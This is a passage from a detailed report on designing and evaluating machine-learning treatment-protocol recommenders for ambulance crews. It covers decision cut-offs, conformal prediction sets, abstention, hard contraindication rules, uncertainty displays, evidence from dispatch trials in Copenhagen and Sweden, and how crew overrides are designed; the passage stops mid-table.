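| Cut-off | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Probability for this patient | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Expected harm of acting | 0.90 | 3.96 |
| Expected harm of not acting | 1.90 | 0.56 |
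| Better choice | Prepare it | Do not give it yet |

A cut-off of 0.50 for every order would give the wrong result in both cases. No other single cut-off would work for both, because it would have to be below 0.10 to show the epinephrine and above 0.56 to withhold the nitroglycerin.

The formula compares only two options, but for a medicine it is usually better for the crew to check the protocol's conditions for the drug first. The recommender should therefore suggest that the crew prepare for a treatment and decide whether to give it after making those checks.

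Lee and colleagues also argue that cut-offs should reflect clinical consequences and differ between dispatch tasks, but their review gives no values ready to use. None of the 11 model-development studies they reviewed reported a decision-curve analysis, which tests whether using a model at various cut-offs would do more good than harm.

A medical director's estimate of W should account for the effect on the crew's attention, since people who see many false alerts may stop reading them. The formula also needs recalibrated scores, because raw scores that are too high, like the Nanning severity scores, would trigger action for patients who are really below the cut-off.

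### When a list is better than one suggestion

A simple rule is to give each protocol its own cut-off for preparation and show every protocol that passes. The system then suggests one protocol, lists several, or abstains if none passes. The general medical protocol needs little special preparation, so its cut-off can be high and it will rarely appear on the screen.

Published results suggest that a short list helps, but with diminishing returns as it gets longer. In *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, extending the list from one protocol to three raised accuracy on charted primary symptoms by 15 percentage points, and extending it to five added another 5. On the 42 synthetic conversations, which were harder, the gains were 16 and 14 points. A fixed-length list will therefore be too long for easy calls and too short for difficult ones.

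### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list whose length varies with the difficulty of the call, and which contains the recorded protocol at a rate the service chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used method, split conformal prediction. With 1,000 calls and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

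1. Set aside 1,000 past calls that the model did not train on. These are the calibration calls.
2. For each call, subtract the recommender's score for the recorded protocol from 1. If the crew recorded cardiac chest pain and the recommender had scored it 0.70, the result is 0.30. A large result means that the recommender had given the recorded protocol a low score.
3. Sort the 1,000 results from smallest to largest. The position of the cut-off is (1,000 + 1) × 0.90 = 900.9, rounded up to 901.
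4. On a new call, do the same subtraction for every protocol, and list those whose result is no larger than the 901st smallest.

If the 901st result is 0.85, the list includes every protocol that scores at least 0.15. The man with chest pain therefore gets two protocols, cardiac chest pain (0.70) and general medical (0.19). A call about a woman in labour might produce one protocol with a score of 0.96, and a vague "sick person" call might produce four.

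The method works because, if the new call comes from the same mix as the 1,000 old ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions when all the results are ranked. The chance that it is no larger than the 901st smallest old result is therefore at least 901 ÷ 1,001, just over 90%.

This reasoning holds even if the model is poor or its scores are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces long lists. If the scores were random, a recommender with 43 protocols would have to list about 39 of them to include the right one 90% of the time.

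The 90% is an average over all calls, so it does not apply specifically to the man with chest pain. Nine in ten lists will include the recorded protocol, but the misses may be concentrated among older patients or on night shifts. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple method gives the shortest lists on average but tends to miss too often in difficult groups. They describe an alternative that adds protocols, highest score first, until the total reaches a cut-off also set from calibration calls. With a cut-off of 0.95, the man's list would have three protocols, because the first two total 0.89 (0.70 + 0.19) and the breathing difficulty protocol brings the total to 0.98.

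The guarantee also depends on future calls resembling past ones. New treatment protocols, a flu epidemic or different call-taker questions could change how often the lists are right.

If a service abstains from showing some prediction sets, the ones it does show can be less accurate than the full group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 lists contain the recorded protocol, and the service hides the 300 longest to avoid cluttering the screen. Long lists usually contain the recorded protocol, so perhaps 290 of those 300 did. The crews then see 700 lists, of which 610 (87%) contain it. A service that wants 90% among the lists it displays has to measure the rate for those lists separately.

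### A guarantee for each protocol

Lists that include the right protocol for 90% of calls on average can still nearly always miss a particular protocol. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe imaginary software that reads head scans. Its lists include the right diagnosis 90% of the time but name only common, fairly harmless conditions, never bleeding inside the skull. In a real test on a large collection of photographs, the lists contained the right label for 89.8% of all photographs but only 50.8% of those showing a water jug.

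The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each protocol, using only the calibration calls in which crews recorded that protocol. This takes more data. With nine examples and a 90% target, the cut-off is at position (9 + 1) × 0.90 = 9, the largest of the nine results. With eight examples, the position is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there are only eight results. Keeping the guarantee then requires including that protocol in every list.

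If a service has 15 protocols with fewer than nine examples each, every list will include all 15. For a protocol that crews record on one call in 5,000, collecting nine examples takes about 45,000 calls on average. Stricter targets need more examples, at least 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

A cut-off based on the minimum number of examples can still be unreliable. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with ten examples and a 90% target has about an 11% chance of a true rate below 80%. They propose pooling classes whose scores follow similar patterns and using one cut-off for each pool. Classes too rare to place in a pool get the general cut-off. Pooling shortens the lists, but the guarantee then applies to each pool as a whole, not to each protocol in it.

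An ambulance service could reasonably set separate cut-offs only for protocols that are dangerous to miss and have enough examples. For very rare emergencies, such as some poisonings, a written rule based on keywords in the call may work better than any statistical cut-off.

### The cost of showing nothing

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Abstention addresses this complaint, but it withholds some correct suggestions. The table uses the 1,000 invented top suggestions from the reliability diagram in the previous section.

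| Lowest score band shown | Suggestions shown | Right | Share right | Correct suggestions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (all shown) | 1,000 | 655 | 66% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 900 | 622 | 69% | 33 |
| 0.70 | 700 | 522 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 336 | 84% | 319 |

The bottom row has 281 fewer wrong suggestions than the top row, but also 319 fewer right ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise 84% accuracy for software that shows nothing on 60% of calls, so buyers should ask for both the accuracy and the share of calls with no suggestion.

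*Automatic ovarian tumors recognition system based on ensemble convolutional neural network* describes the same trade-off for ultrasound images. Raising the cut-off reduces wrong decisions but sends more images to staff for manual review. Abstaining is less of a problem in an ambulance, because the crew will examine the patient anyway and loses only some time to prepare.

When the software suggests no order, it should display a message such as "No suggestion: too little information from the call." A crew could take a blank space to mean that the patient is not seriously ill or that the software has crashed. The service should also set the cut-off itself rather than rely on a language model to indicate when it lacks information, which GPT-5 mostly failed to do in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test.

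### Which callers get no suggestion

The recommender may abstain mostly for patients whose callers cannot describe them well. A daughter phoning from another city cannot see whether her mother is sweating. A caller who speaks little of the call-taker's language may get across only "sick" and an address. In both cases the recommender has little text, so its scores are spread over many protocols and none passes the cut-off.

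An overall abstention rate can hide a much higher rate for some callers. Suppose the recommender abstains on 20% of 900 calls from people who are with the patient and speak the call-taker's language, and on 60% of 100 other calls. The overall rate is only 24%. An audit of displayed suggestions would also miss the difference if those suggestions were equally accurate in both groups. To detect it, the service has to compare abstention rates by language, use of an interpreter, and whether the caller could see the patient. Published research offers little to compare these rates with. Lee and colleagues found that dispatch studies incompletely reported patients' demographic details and the languages covered.

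Lowering the cut-off for these callers would produce more suggestions, but more of them would be wrong. It is better to get more information. The software could prompt the call-taker to bring in an interpreter or ask whether anyone is with the patient, and then score the call again.

Busy centres lack the time for that. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Norwegian dispatchers said that their workload and a target of answering 90% of calls within 10 seconds made them feel they had to keep calls short. They therefore gathered less about medical history and medicines. A recommender in such a centre would probably abstain most often when staff were busiest.

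### Rules that no score can bypass

Some orders are unsafe to show however high the score is. If a drug is given to children at 0.01 mg per kilogram, a 12 kg child needs 0.12 mg and a 36 kg child needs 0.36 mg. Software that does not know the child's weight, or at least the age from which to estimate it, should not show a dose, even if the protocol scores 0.99, because the score does not measure the child's size.

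Even if the model is trained on allergies and ages, a hard rule is needed after it to remove contraindicated orders whatever their score. In the simple classifier described earlier, a complaint of chest pain added 2.2 points to the cardiac protocol. If a recorded aspirin allergy subtracted 1.5 points from an aspirin suggestion, a strong enough description of chest pain could still outweigh the allergy.

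The dispatch record will often lack the field that a rule needs, so each rule must also cover an empty field.

| Rule | If the call data contain the answer | If the field is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based dose | Show the dose only if the age or weight is plausible and has a unit | Show the protocol without a dose |
| Known allergy | Remove the drug and display the allergy | Show the drug with a prompt to ask about allergies |
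| Crew's scope of practice | Remove orders that this crew may not carry out | Show only orders open to every level of crew |

When the allergy field is empty, a prompt to ask about allergies is better than assuming an answer. Assuming the patient has no allergy would be dangerous, while assuming an allergy would be safe but would remove aspirin from nearly every chest pain call, because call-takers rarely have time to fill the field in.

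The scope rule should apply to individual orders. If the software hid the whole chest pain protocol from an EMT because some steps are for paramedics only, it would withhold useful information. These rules limit only what the software displays. If the man's "allergy" turns out to be an upset stomach, the crew can still use its judgement under the written protocol.

The system in *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* suggests drugs and doses, but its inputs have no separate field for weight or allergies. A service would have to add both fields before it could apply the rules in the table.

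### Numbers, words or colours

The experiments on showing uncertainty to clinicians covered medical images, pills and staff rotas, and most of them measured trust. None involved crews choosing a protocol on the way to a patient.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images with help from software that was about 80% accurate. Some of the software's suggestions came with a confidence score, shown as a percentage. Compared with suggestions that had no score, scores below 90% slightly lowered the clinicians' trust and agreement and made them take longer, which is a sensible reaction to a doubtful suggestion. According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust, but the rise reported in the results was small and could easily be chance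 (p = 0.169).

The accuracy results probably contain a misprint. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when clinicians saw high scores (p = 0.020, statistically significant) and by 8.7 points when they saw low scores (p = 0.675, not significant). For both to be right, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first. For trust, agreement and time, however, the estimates for high and low scores are almost equally precise. If the two falls were swapped by mistake, the accuracy estimates would be about equally precise too, and accuracy would have fallen by 8.7 points with high scores. That would be much stronger evidence of overreliance than the paper claims. Either way, every clinician saw the conditions in the same order, so tiredness or harder images could explain part of the fall.

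In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), thirty pharmacists checked pills with software that recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle, and half of them also saw a histogram of the software's probabilities. The histogram group ended with more trust in the software, but the evidence for this is weak because the reported p-value of 0.04 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.07. The histogram group's trust also fell further when the software approved a wrong drug, though this happened only twice in 100 trials.

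Other results are mixed. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians who reviewed scans trusted the software more when they saw its uncertainty (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2) and finished about seven seconds sooner. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted high-confidence and low-confidence predictions about equally (6.95 and 6.96). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that showing uncertainty made users less confident in their decisions, but that their confidence had no clear relation to their performance. A crew's trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a display works, so a service should test whether crews accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones.

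The evidence against using words alone is stronger, although it comes from the general public. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that average interpretations of "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. In 10 of the 12 groups asked about their preferences, most people preferred numbers, with or without words. One reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which giving readers a key that matched words to percentages made their interpretations only slightly more consistent.

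Colours are quick to read, and *Risk prediction tools for cancer in primary care* cites a study of simulated consultations which suggested that family doctors may prefer red, amber and green, with the number available if they want it. However, readers in the forecasting experiment behind *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) read the same three colours as showing danger as well as uncertainty. On a crew's screen, a red "cardiac chest pain" could mean that the patient is in danger or that the suggestion is weak, and those meanings call for opposite reactions.

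The safest starting point is to show a rounded number, explain in words what it refers to, and use colour only for warnings from the hard rules. For the man with chest pain, the screen might read: "Prepare for cardiac chest pain. Crews recorded this protocol in about 7 of 10 calls with this score. Ask about aspirin allergy."

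## What happened when call centre staff were given machine advice

Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials among the 18 dispatch studies in their review, and both took place in call centres. In Copenhagen, alerts about possible cardiac arrests made no clear difference to how many arrests call-takers recognised. In Sweden, software that ranked waiting patients by risk modestly improved the choice of who got the next ambulance. Neither trial tested the choice of a treatment protocol, although the Swedish software used much the same information as a recommender would.

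### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that analysed emergency calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The call-takers were nurses (70%) and paramedics (30%) with six weeks of extra training. Every second, the model recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the call-taker's main screen. In the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not show it. Call-takers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

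The model detected 85.0% of 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests from the emergency calls, compared with 77.5% for the call-takers. Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the cases the call-takers identified as arrests.

The trial's main comparison covered 654 calls in which the model had flagged an arrest and the national registry later confirmed it.

| Result for confirmed arrests | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
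|---|---|---|
| Number of arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Delay from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Call-taker started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about −2 to +7 percentage points, so the alerts could still have had a useful effect that the trial was too small to detect. (One of the paper's tables prints 93.7% for the alert group, but 296 out of 318 is 93.1%.)

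The delays are stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. Call-takers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert when they saw it, and 22 seconds after when they didn't.

Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as "some concerns". The trial's researchers registered it only in August 2019, almost a year after it began. The same call-takers handled both groups of calls, so anything they learned from the alerts could have improved their performance on calls without alerts. An overloaded server left about a quarter of calls unprocessed, but these were spread evenly across call-takers and times of day.

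### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the call-takers did not comply with the alerts. They write that they should have provided more training and that staff need confidence in the model. They also recommend reducing false alarms. Another possible reason for the non-compliance is that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. The trial did not test any of these possible reasons.

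The trial's design also left little room for the alerts to improve recognition. It counted only arrests that the model had flagged, and call-takers recognised 90.5% of those without help. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around a 10-point improvement, but even if call-takers had followed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 points.

False alarms gave call-takers good reason to be cautious. In the group assigned to see alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts were false. The whole centre had about five alerts a day, of which one was right. A call-taker might sensibly have finished asking about breathing and consciousness before acting on an alert.

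Obeying every alert in both groups would have led to 54 more recognised arrests, made up of the 22 that call-takers missed despite an alert and the 32 they missed without one. It would also have sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to patients who had not had an arrest, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. A medical director could reasonably accept that trade-off, but has to decide in advance and tell the staff, because a call-taker in the middle of a call cannot work out whether one more false alarm is worthwhile.

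The other 2,764 false alerts concerned patients who received a full cardiac arrest response anyway. In many of these calls, the call-taker had probably also thought an arrest was possible. The trial left false alerts out of its main comparison, so it cannot show whether seeing one made a call-taker more likely to send the wrong response.

### Calls that mislead both the model and the call-taker

A human check is most useful when the person and the software make different mistakes. In Copenhagen, the staff and the software seem to have had trouble with many of the same calls.

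In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) examined the model's errors in 169,236 calls from the trial period. Among the arrests it missed, the caller described a completely different condition in 31%, the patient was reportedly breathing normally in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. Among its false alarms, 28% involved a patient reported as unconscious, and 13% involved people who had been dead too long for resuscitation.

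These percentages do not show how much each feature raises the risk of a miss. If language barriers were also present in 23% of the arrests the model detected, they would not have made a miss any more likely. Lee and colleagues rated the analysis at high risk of bias.

All three features can mislead people too. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies of how call-takers recognise cardiac arrest. When call-takers missed an arrest, the reason was often unclear information about breathing, because a patient in cardiac arrest may still gasp and callers can mistake this for breathing. Recognition also took longer when the caller named a condition and the call-taker asked about it before checking breathing and consciousness. In one of the studies, callers gave contradictory information about consciousness in 54% of the missed arrests.

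The evidence on language barriers is thinner. *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables*, compiled for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), includes a study in which recognition took longer on calls with a language barrier. *Help seeking and barriers to emergency care*, which covers only 17 calls, links delayed or missed recognition to language barriers and to callers relaying information from someone else.

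The Copenhagen figures give a rough estimate of how many arrests both the model and the call-takers missed. The model missed 15% of arrests and the call-takers missed 22.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 3% (0.15 × 0.225). But call-takers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests that the model flagged, or about 8% of all arrests (0.095 × 0.85). That leaves about 14% that both missed, more than four times what independent mistakes would produce. The true figure could be quite different, because the trial excluded some flagged calls and auditors listened only to recordings of flagged arrests.

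Call-takers can sometimes tell when a caller's answer is misleading. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (2025) examined calls that call-takers had treated as cardiac arrests. In those where the caller had simply said that the patient was breathing, 69% of patients were in cardiac arrest. The researchers think that something else the caller said must have contradicted the answer. A recommender that receives only "breathing: yes" would not have that information unless the call-taker typed it in.

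A protocol recommender would also carry over any mistake in the call-taker's choice of category, so a crew should not treat the category and the software's suggestion as two independent assessments.

### Ranking waiting patients in Sweden

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which several patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free. Their trial ran at two Swedish dispatch centres between February 2021 and December 2024. It included adults whom a nurse had assessed as needing an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

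When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher assigning it selected the waiting patients on a screen and pressed a button to compare them. The system then showed or withheld its advice at random. When it showed advice, it marked the patient with the highest risk score in red if its confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher discussed the patients with the nurses who had taken the calls, and could send the ambulance to any of the patients.

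The model used the patient's age, sex and call type, the answers to scripted questions, and the nurses' typed notes. It estimated the chances of four outcomes: an abnormal first assessment by the crew, urgent transport, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. It then combined these estimates into one score.

The researchers judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. A choice was correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS when crews took their first measurements. Ties also counted as correct.

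| Who chose the patient | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Staff without advice | 62.5% |
| Staff with advice | 68.3% |
| The software alone (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The advice led to about six more correct choices per 100 comparisons. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63. Staff also decided faster with advice. The median time from the comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned the speed analysis in advance.

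The result was only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.047 against the usual limit of 0.05. Spangler and colleagues warn that using different random numbers to fill in missing vital signs could make it non-significant. The trial also ended with 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500, because the researchers needed to include it in a doctoral thesis.

Some dispatchers may also have tried to get around the randomisation. The software assigned repeated comparisons of the same patients to the same group, but a dispatcher could get a new assignment by adding another patient. Before exclusions, the advice group had 969 comparisons and the control group had 876, a larger imbalance than chance would usually produce. If dispatchers mainly tried again when they were unsure, the control group would have lost some of its hardest cases. This would make the advice look less useful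 than it was, but it can't be confirmed. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

NEWS may also have favoured the software. Spangler and colleagues chose NEWS partly because the model was not trained to predict it, but they had weighted the model's four outcomes to make its risk score behave like NEWS. Compared with the staff, the software more often chose patients with breathing difficulty or fever, which directly affect the vital signs that NEWS measures. Staff may have had good reasons to choose a different patient, such as severe pain, which NEWS does not include.

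### When staff departed from the ranking

Staff who saw the software's advice overrode its top-ranked choice of patient in 19.1% of comparisons, while staff who could not see the ranking chose a different patient from the software in 46.0%. The advice therefore seems to have changed about 27 choices in every 100.

The published percentages also suggest that staff decided when to override the software about as well as if they had chosen at random. Had they always followed it, they would have made 9.7 more correct choices per 100 than the control group (72.2 − 62.5). They actually made 5.8 more, or 60% of that gain. They gave way in 58% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed (26.9 ÷ 46.0), and giving way in the same number of cases at random would have produced about 58% of the gain. The results are uncertain enough that staff may have had some skill that the trial was too small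 to detect.

The confidence colours also had little effect on what staff did. They followed 81.7% of the high-confidence rankings and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones. The last two rows below are calculated from the published percentages and are approximate.

| | High confidence (red) | Low confidence (orange) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the ranking | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Ranking was correct | 78.5% | 67.4% |
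| Times staff overrode it | 52 | 74 |
| Net loss of correct choices from overriding | 23 | 3 |

Staff lost little accuracy by overriding low-confidence rankings, but when they overrode a high-confidence one, they rejected a correct choice almost half the time. If they had followed every high-confidence (red) ranking and kept making their own decisions on the low-confidence (orange) ones, they would have been correct in 71.8% of comparisons, nearly as often as if they had always followed the software. Spangler and colleagues calculated this after the trial, so another trial should test the approach before a service relies on it.

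Compliance did not change significantly over the nearly four-year trial. Accuracy in the control group did not improve either, so there is no sign that staff learned from the rankings and applied the lessons when they had no advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite having evidence that should lead one to reject it. Researchers can measure it directly by giving clinicians deliberately wrong suggestions about cases that similar clinicians get right without help. Neither dispatch trial did this. Rezaeian and colleagues' ultrasound experiment gave only uncertain signs of overreliance on high confidence scores.

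The Swedish results limit how many wrong rankings staff can have corrected. The software ranked the wrong patient first in about 184 of the 660 comparisons with advice. Staff overrode it about 126 times, and these overrides introduced about 26 more mistakes than they corrected. Staff can therefore have corrected at most 50 mistakes, because 50 corrections and 76 new mistakes would account for all 126 overrides. In at least 134 of the 184 cases (73%), the ambulance still went to the wrong patient, as measured by NEWS.

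Staff had the final say but corrected only a minority of the software's mistakes. This does not measure automation bias, because staff without advice also chose the wrong patient in 37.5% of comparisons, and those with advice may have made many of the uncorrected mistakes anyway. The shorter decision time could mean that the advice settled difficult discussions sooner, or that staff examined the patients less carefully.

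### Overriding a coded dispatch protocol

Call-takers were overriding software long before these trials. Many centres use the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which uses written rules to turn a caller's answers into a priority code. In London, call-takers could raise the code if they thought the patient needed more help than the rules indicated.

In *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability* (2007), Clawson, Olola and colleagues used a year of London Ambulance Service records to check whether call-takers were right to raise a patient's code by one level. They compared these patients with those who stayed at the original level. If the call-takers had good judgement, crews should have found more cardiac arrests and more patients needing urgent transport in the group whose codes were raised.

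The study found no significant difference. For the lower of the two levels studied, the odds ratio for urgent transport was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 2.33). The odds of needing urgent transport could therefore have been anywhere from about a third to more than twice as high among the patients whose code was raised. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from 0 to 41.

Clawson and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the belief that call-takers can accurately tell when a patient needs more than the rules suggest, but the intervals are much too wide to support that conclusion. The study also covered only decisions to raise a code, so it does not show whether call-takers can safely lower one.

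The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. In a later letter, *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) call themselves the "stewards" of the dispatch system. They were defending it against the high over-triage rate in the Quebec study by Nicoletta and colleagues. They say that study wrongly combined three priority levels into one "urgent" group. The London result may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the study with more overrides.

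Another Swedish study shows how misleading a simple comparison of such decisions can be. In *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues (2022) studied call-takers who could ask a nurse for help. The priority matched the crew's assessment in 50.7% of calls without a nurse and 41.5% of calls with one. Under-triage was also more common with a nurse (32.0% compared with 22.9%).

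Call-takers chose when to ask the nurses, and did so in only about 5% of calls. Those calls were probably harder than the rest, so comparing the two groups does not show that the nurses made things worse. Similarly, clinicians are more likely to override software on unusual calls, so comparing those calls with ordinary ones does not show whether the overrides helped.

The study also measured how well people do at a task closer to protocol choice. When call-takers worked without a nurse's help, the medical condition they selected matched the crew's assessment in 66.4% of calls. The categories and inputs differ too much for a direct comparison with TeleEMS, but the figure suggests that people, too, often find the patient's problem unclear from the call alone.

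### What applies to standing orders

The accuracy of a machine's advice does not predict the accuracy of the people using it. The Copenhagen model detected more cardiac arrests than the call-takers did, but its alerts barely changed what the call-takers did. The Swedish software alone would have been right more often than the staff were with its help. A service therefore has to test a protocol recommender by comparing crews who see its suggestions with crews who do not.

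The two trials also suggest that timing and format matter. Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had to choose between named patients. In Copenhagen, alerts interrupted conversations and were usually wrong. These differences could explain why the Swedish staff used the advice more. But the trials also differed in their tasks, staff and models, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

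Like the Swedish dispatchers, a crew still on its way cannot examine the patient. Paramedics who are with the patient should be better able to spot a wrong suggestion than staff at a desk. The call centre trials cannot show whether they would, or whether the suggestion would make them less likely to look for other explanations.

How crews react may also depend on how often the suggestions are right. If about three in four first suggestions match the recorded protocol, as in the best published tests, crews will have less reason to ignore them than the Copenhagen call-takers did, but they may also check them less carefully.

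Warnings about rare but dangerous conditions would be more like the Copenhagen alerts. At the score of 0.10 that justified preparing epinephrine in the earlier example, nine in ten warnings would be wrong, and crews might learn to ignore them. But preparing a drug takes a few seconds, while accepting an alert in Copenhagen meant sending an ambulance and a physician, so crews may be more willing to act.

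The harm from a mistake is different too. In the Swedish trial, a wrong choice meant a longer wait for a patient whom a nurse had judged low priority, whereas a crew that follows the wrong protocol could give a harmful drug or withhold a necessary one. Neither trial tested whether advice improved patients' survival or recovery, so the trials offer little support for letting a suggestion replace any of the checks that a standing order requires.

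## Designing the override and reading its records

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change the recommender's suggestion. A crew has to be able to enter one in seconds, without looking away from the patient for long, and the medical director needs enough detail in the records to tell good overrides from bad ones. These needs conflict because every extra question on the screen takes up the crew's time.

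### The override on a call

The simplest design has no accept or reject button. The crew has to choose a protocol anyway, so the software can compare that choice with its suggestion and log any difference as an override. For the 58-year-old man with chest pain, it could work like this:

1. On the way, the vehicle terminal shows "Prepare for cardiac chest pain." The crew does not have to respond.
2. When the crew reaches the man, the suggestion shrinks to one line and the paramedic examines him.
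3. She opens a protocol from the usual list on her tablet. The software has not preselected one, so the suggested protocol takes as many taps to open as any other.
4. If she opens the general medical protocol, the software logs an override and removes the suggestion from both crew members' screens. It does not ask her to confirm.
5. If her findings change, she opens another protocol in the same way.

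The crew member responsible for the patient's care should make the choice, and the partner can object aloud. The call-taker can correct the patient's age or add a detail, which may produce a new suggestion, but should not be able to restore one that the crew has rejected. Remote decisions can cause trouble. A clinician interviewed by Hou and colleagues was with a critical patient and wanted a helicopter, but a paramedic who had not yet arrived and had heard the findings only secondhand said no.

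Opening the suggested protocol must not start any treatment. If it created a nitroglycerin order, the order would exist before anyone had measured the man's blood pressure. If it filled in "aspirin 324 mg given" on his chart, the chart would be wrong, because he took his own tablets before the crew arrived. The crew must enter each drug separately, after checking the protocol's conditions for it.

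### Before the crew's choice, after it, or only on disagreement

The software can show its suggestion before the crew chooses a protocol, afterward, or only if the crew's choice differs from the suggestion. The available studies compared these arrangements, or tested one of them, in medical diagnosis and clinic visits, not in the choice of an ambulance protocol.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the software's results and could change their answers. When the software flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. For findings that needed immediate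 care, the rates were closer, at 67% and 65%.

Answering first may make people more resistant to good advice as well as bad. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, the radiologists who answered first did better when the software was wrong (66% correct, compared with 62%) and worse when it was right (94%, compared with 96%), though these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. They changed their answers in only about 5% of the cases where the software disagreed with them, although it was more accurate overall than they were.

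Physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) were more willing to change. They made a diagnosis before seeing advice from a system built on a language model, and each then corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion. The timing of the advice may matter less than having it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether physicians received its opinion first or second.

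AI Consult, used in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, comes close to interrupting only when it disagrees with the clinician. A language model checks the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer in about every 14 visits. There was no significant difference in how many patients said they were not feeling better. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the language model.

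Early in the study, 45% of visits had an initial red response, which interrupted the clinician with a pop-up. That share later fell to 35%. Korom and colleagues take the drop as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid errors, but the clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid the pop-up.

Penda's trials of earlier designs also showed that timing matters. When the check ran as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. In another version, acknowledging one red alert set off the next check, which could produce a chain of pop-ups. In an ambulance, a warning should therefore appear when the paramedic opens a protocol, before she has told the family what will happen. Closing the warning should not trigger another.

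The table compares the time each arrangement would take if a crew needed three seconds to read a suggestion, five to enter a provisional choice and ten to deal with a disagreement, and if the crew and the software disagreed on 30 calls in 100. The times are invented.

| When the suggestion appears | Time per 100 calls | Demand on attention | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
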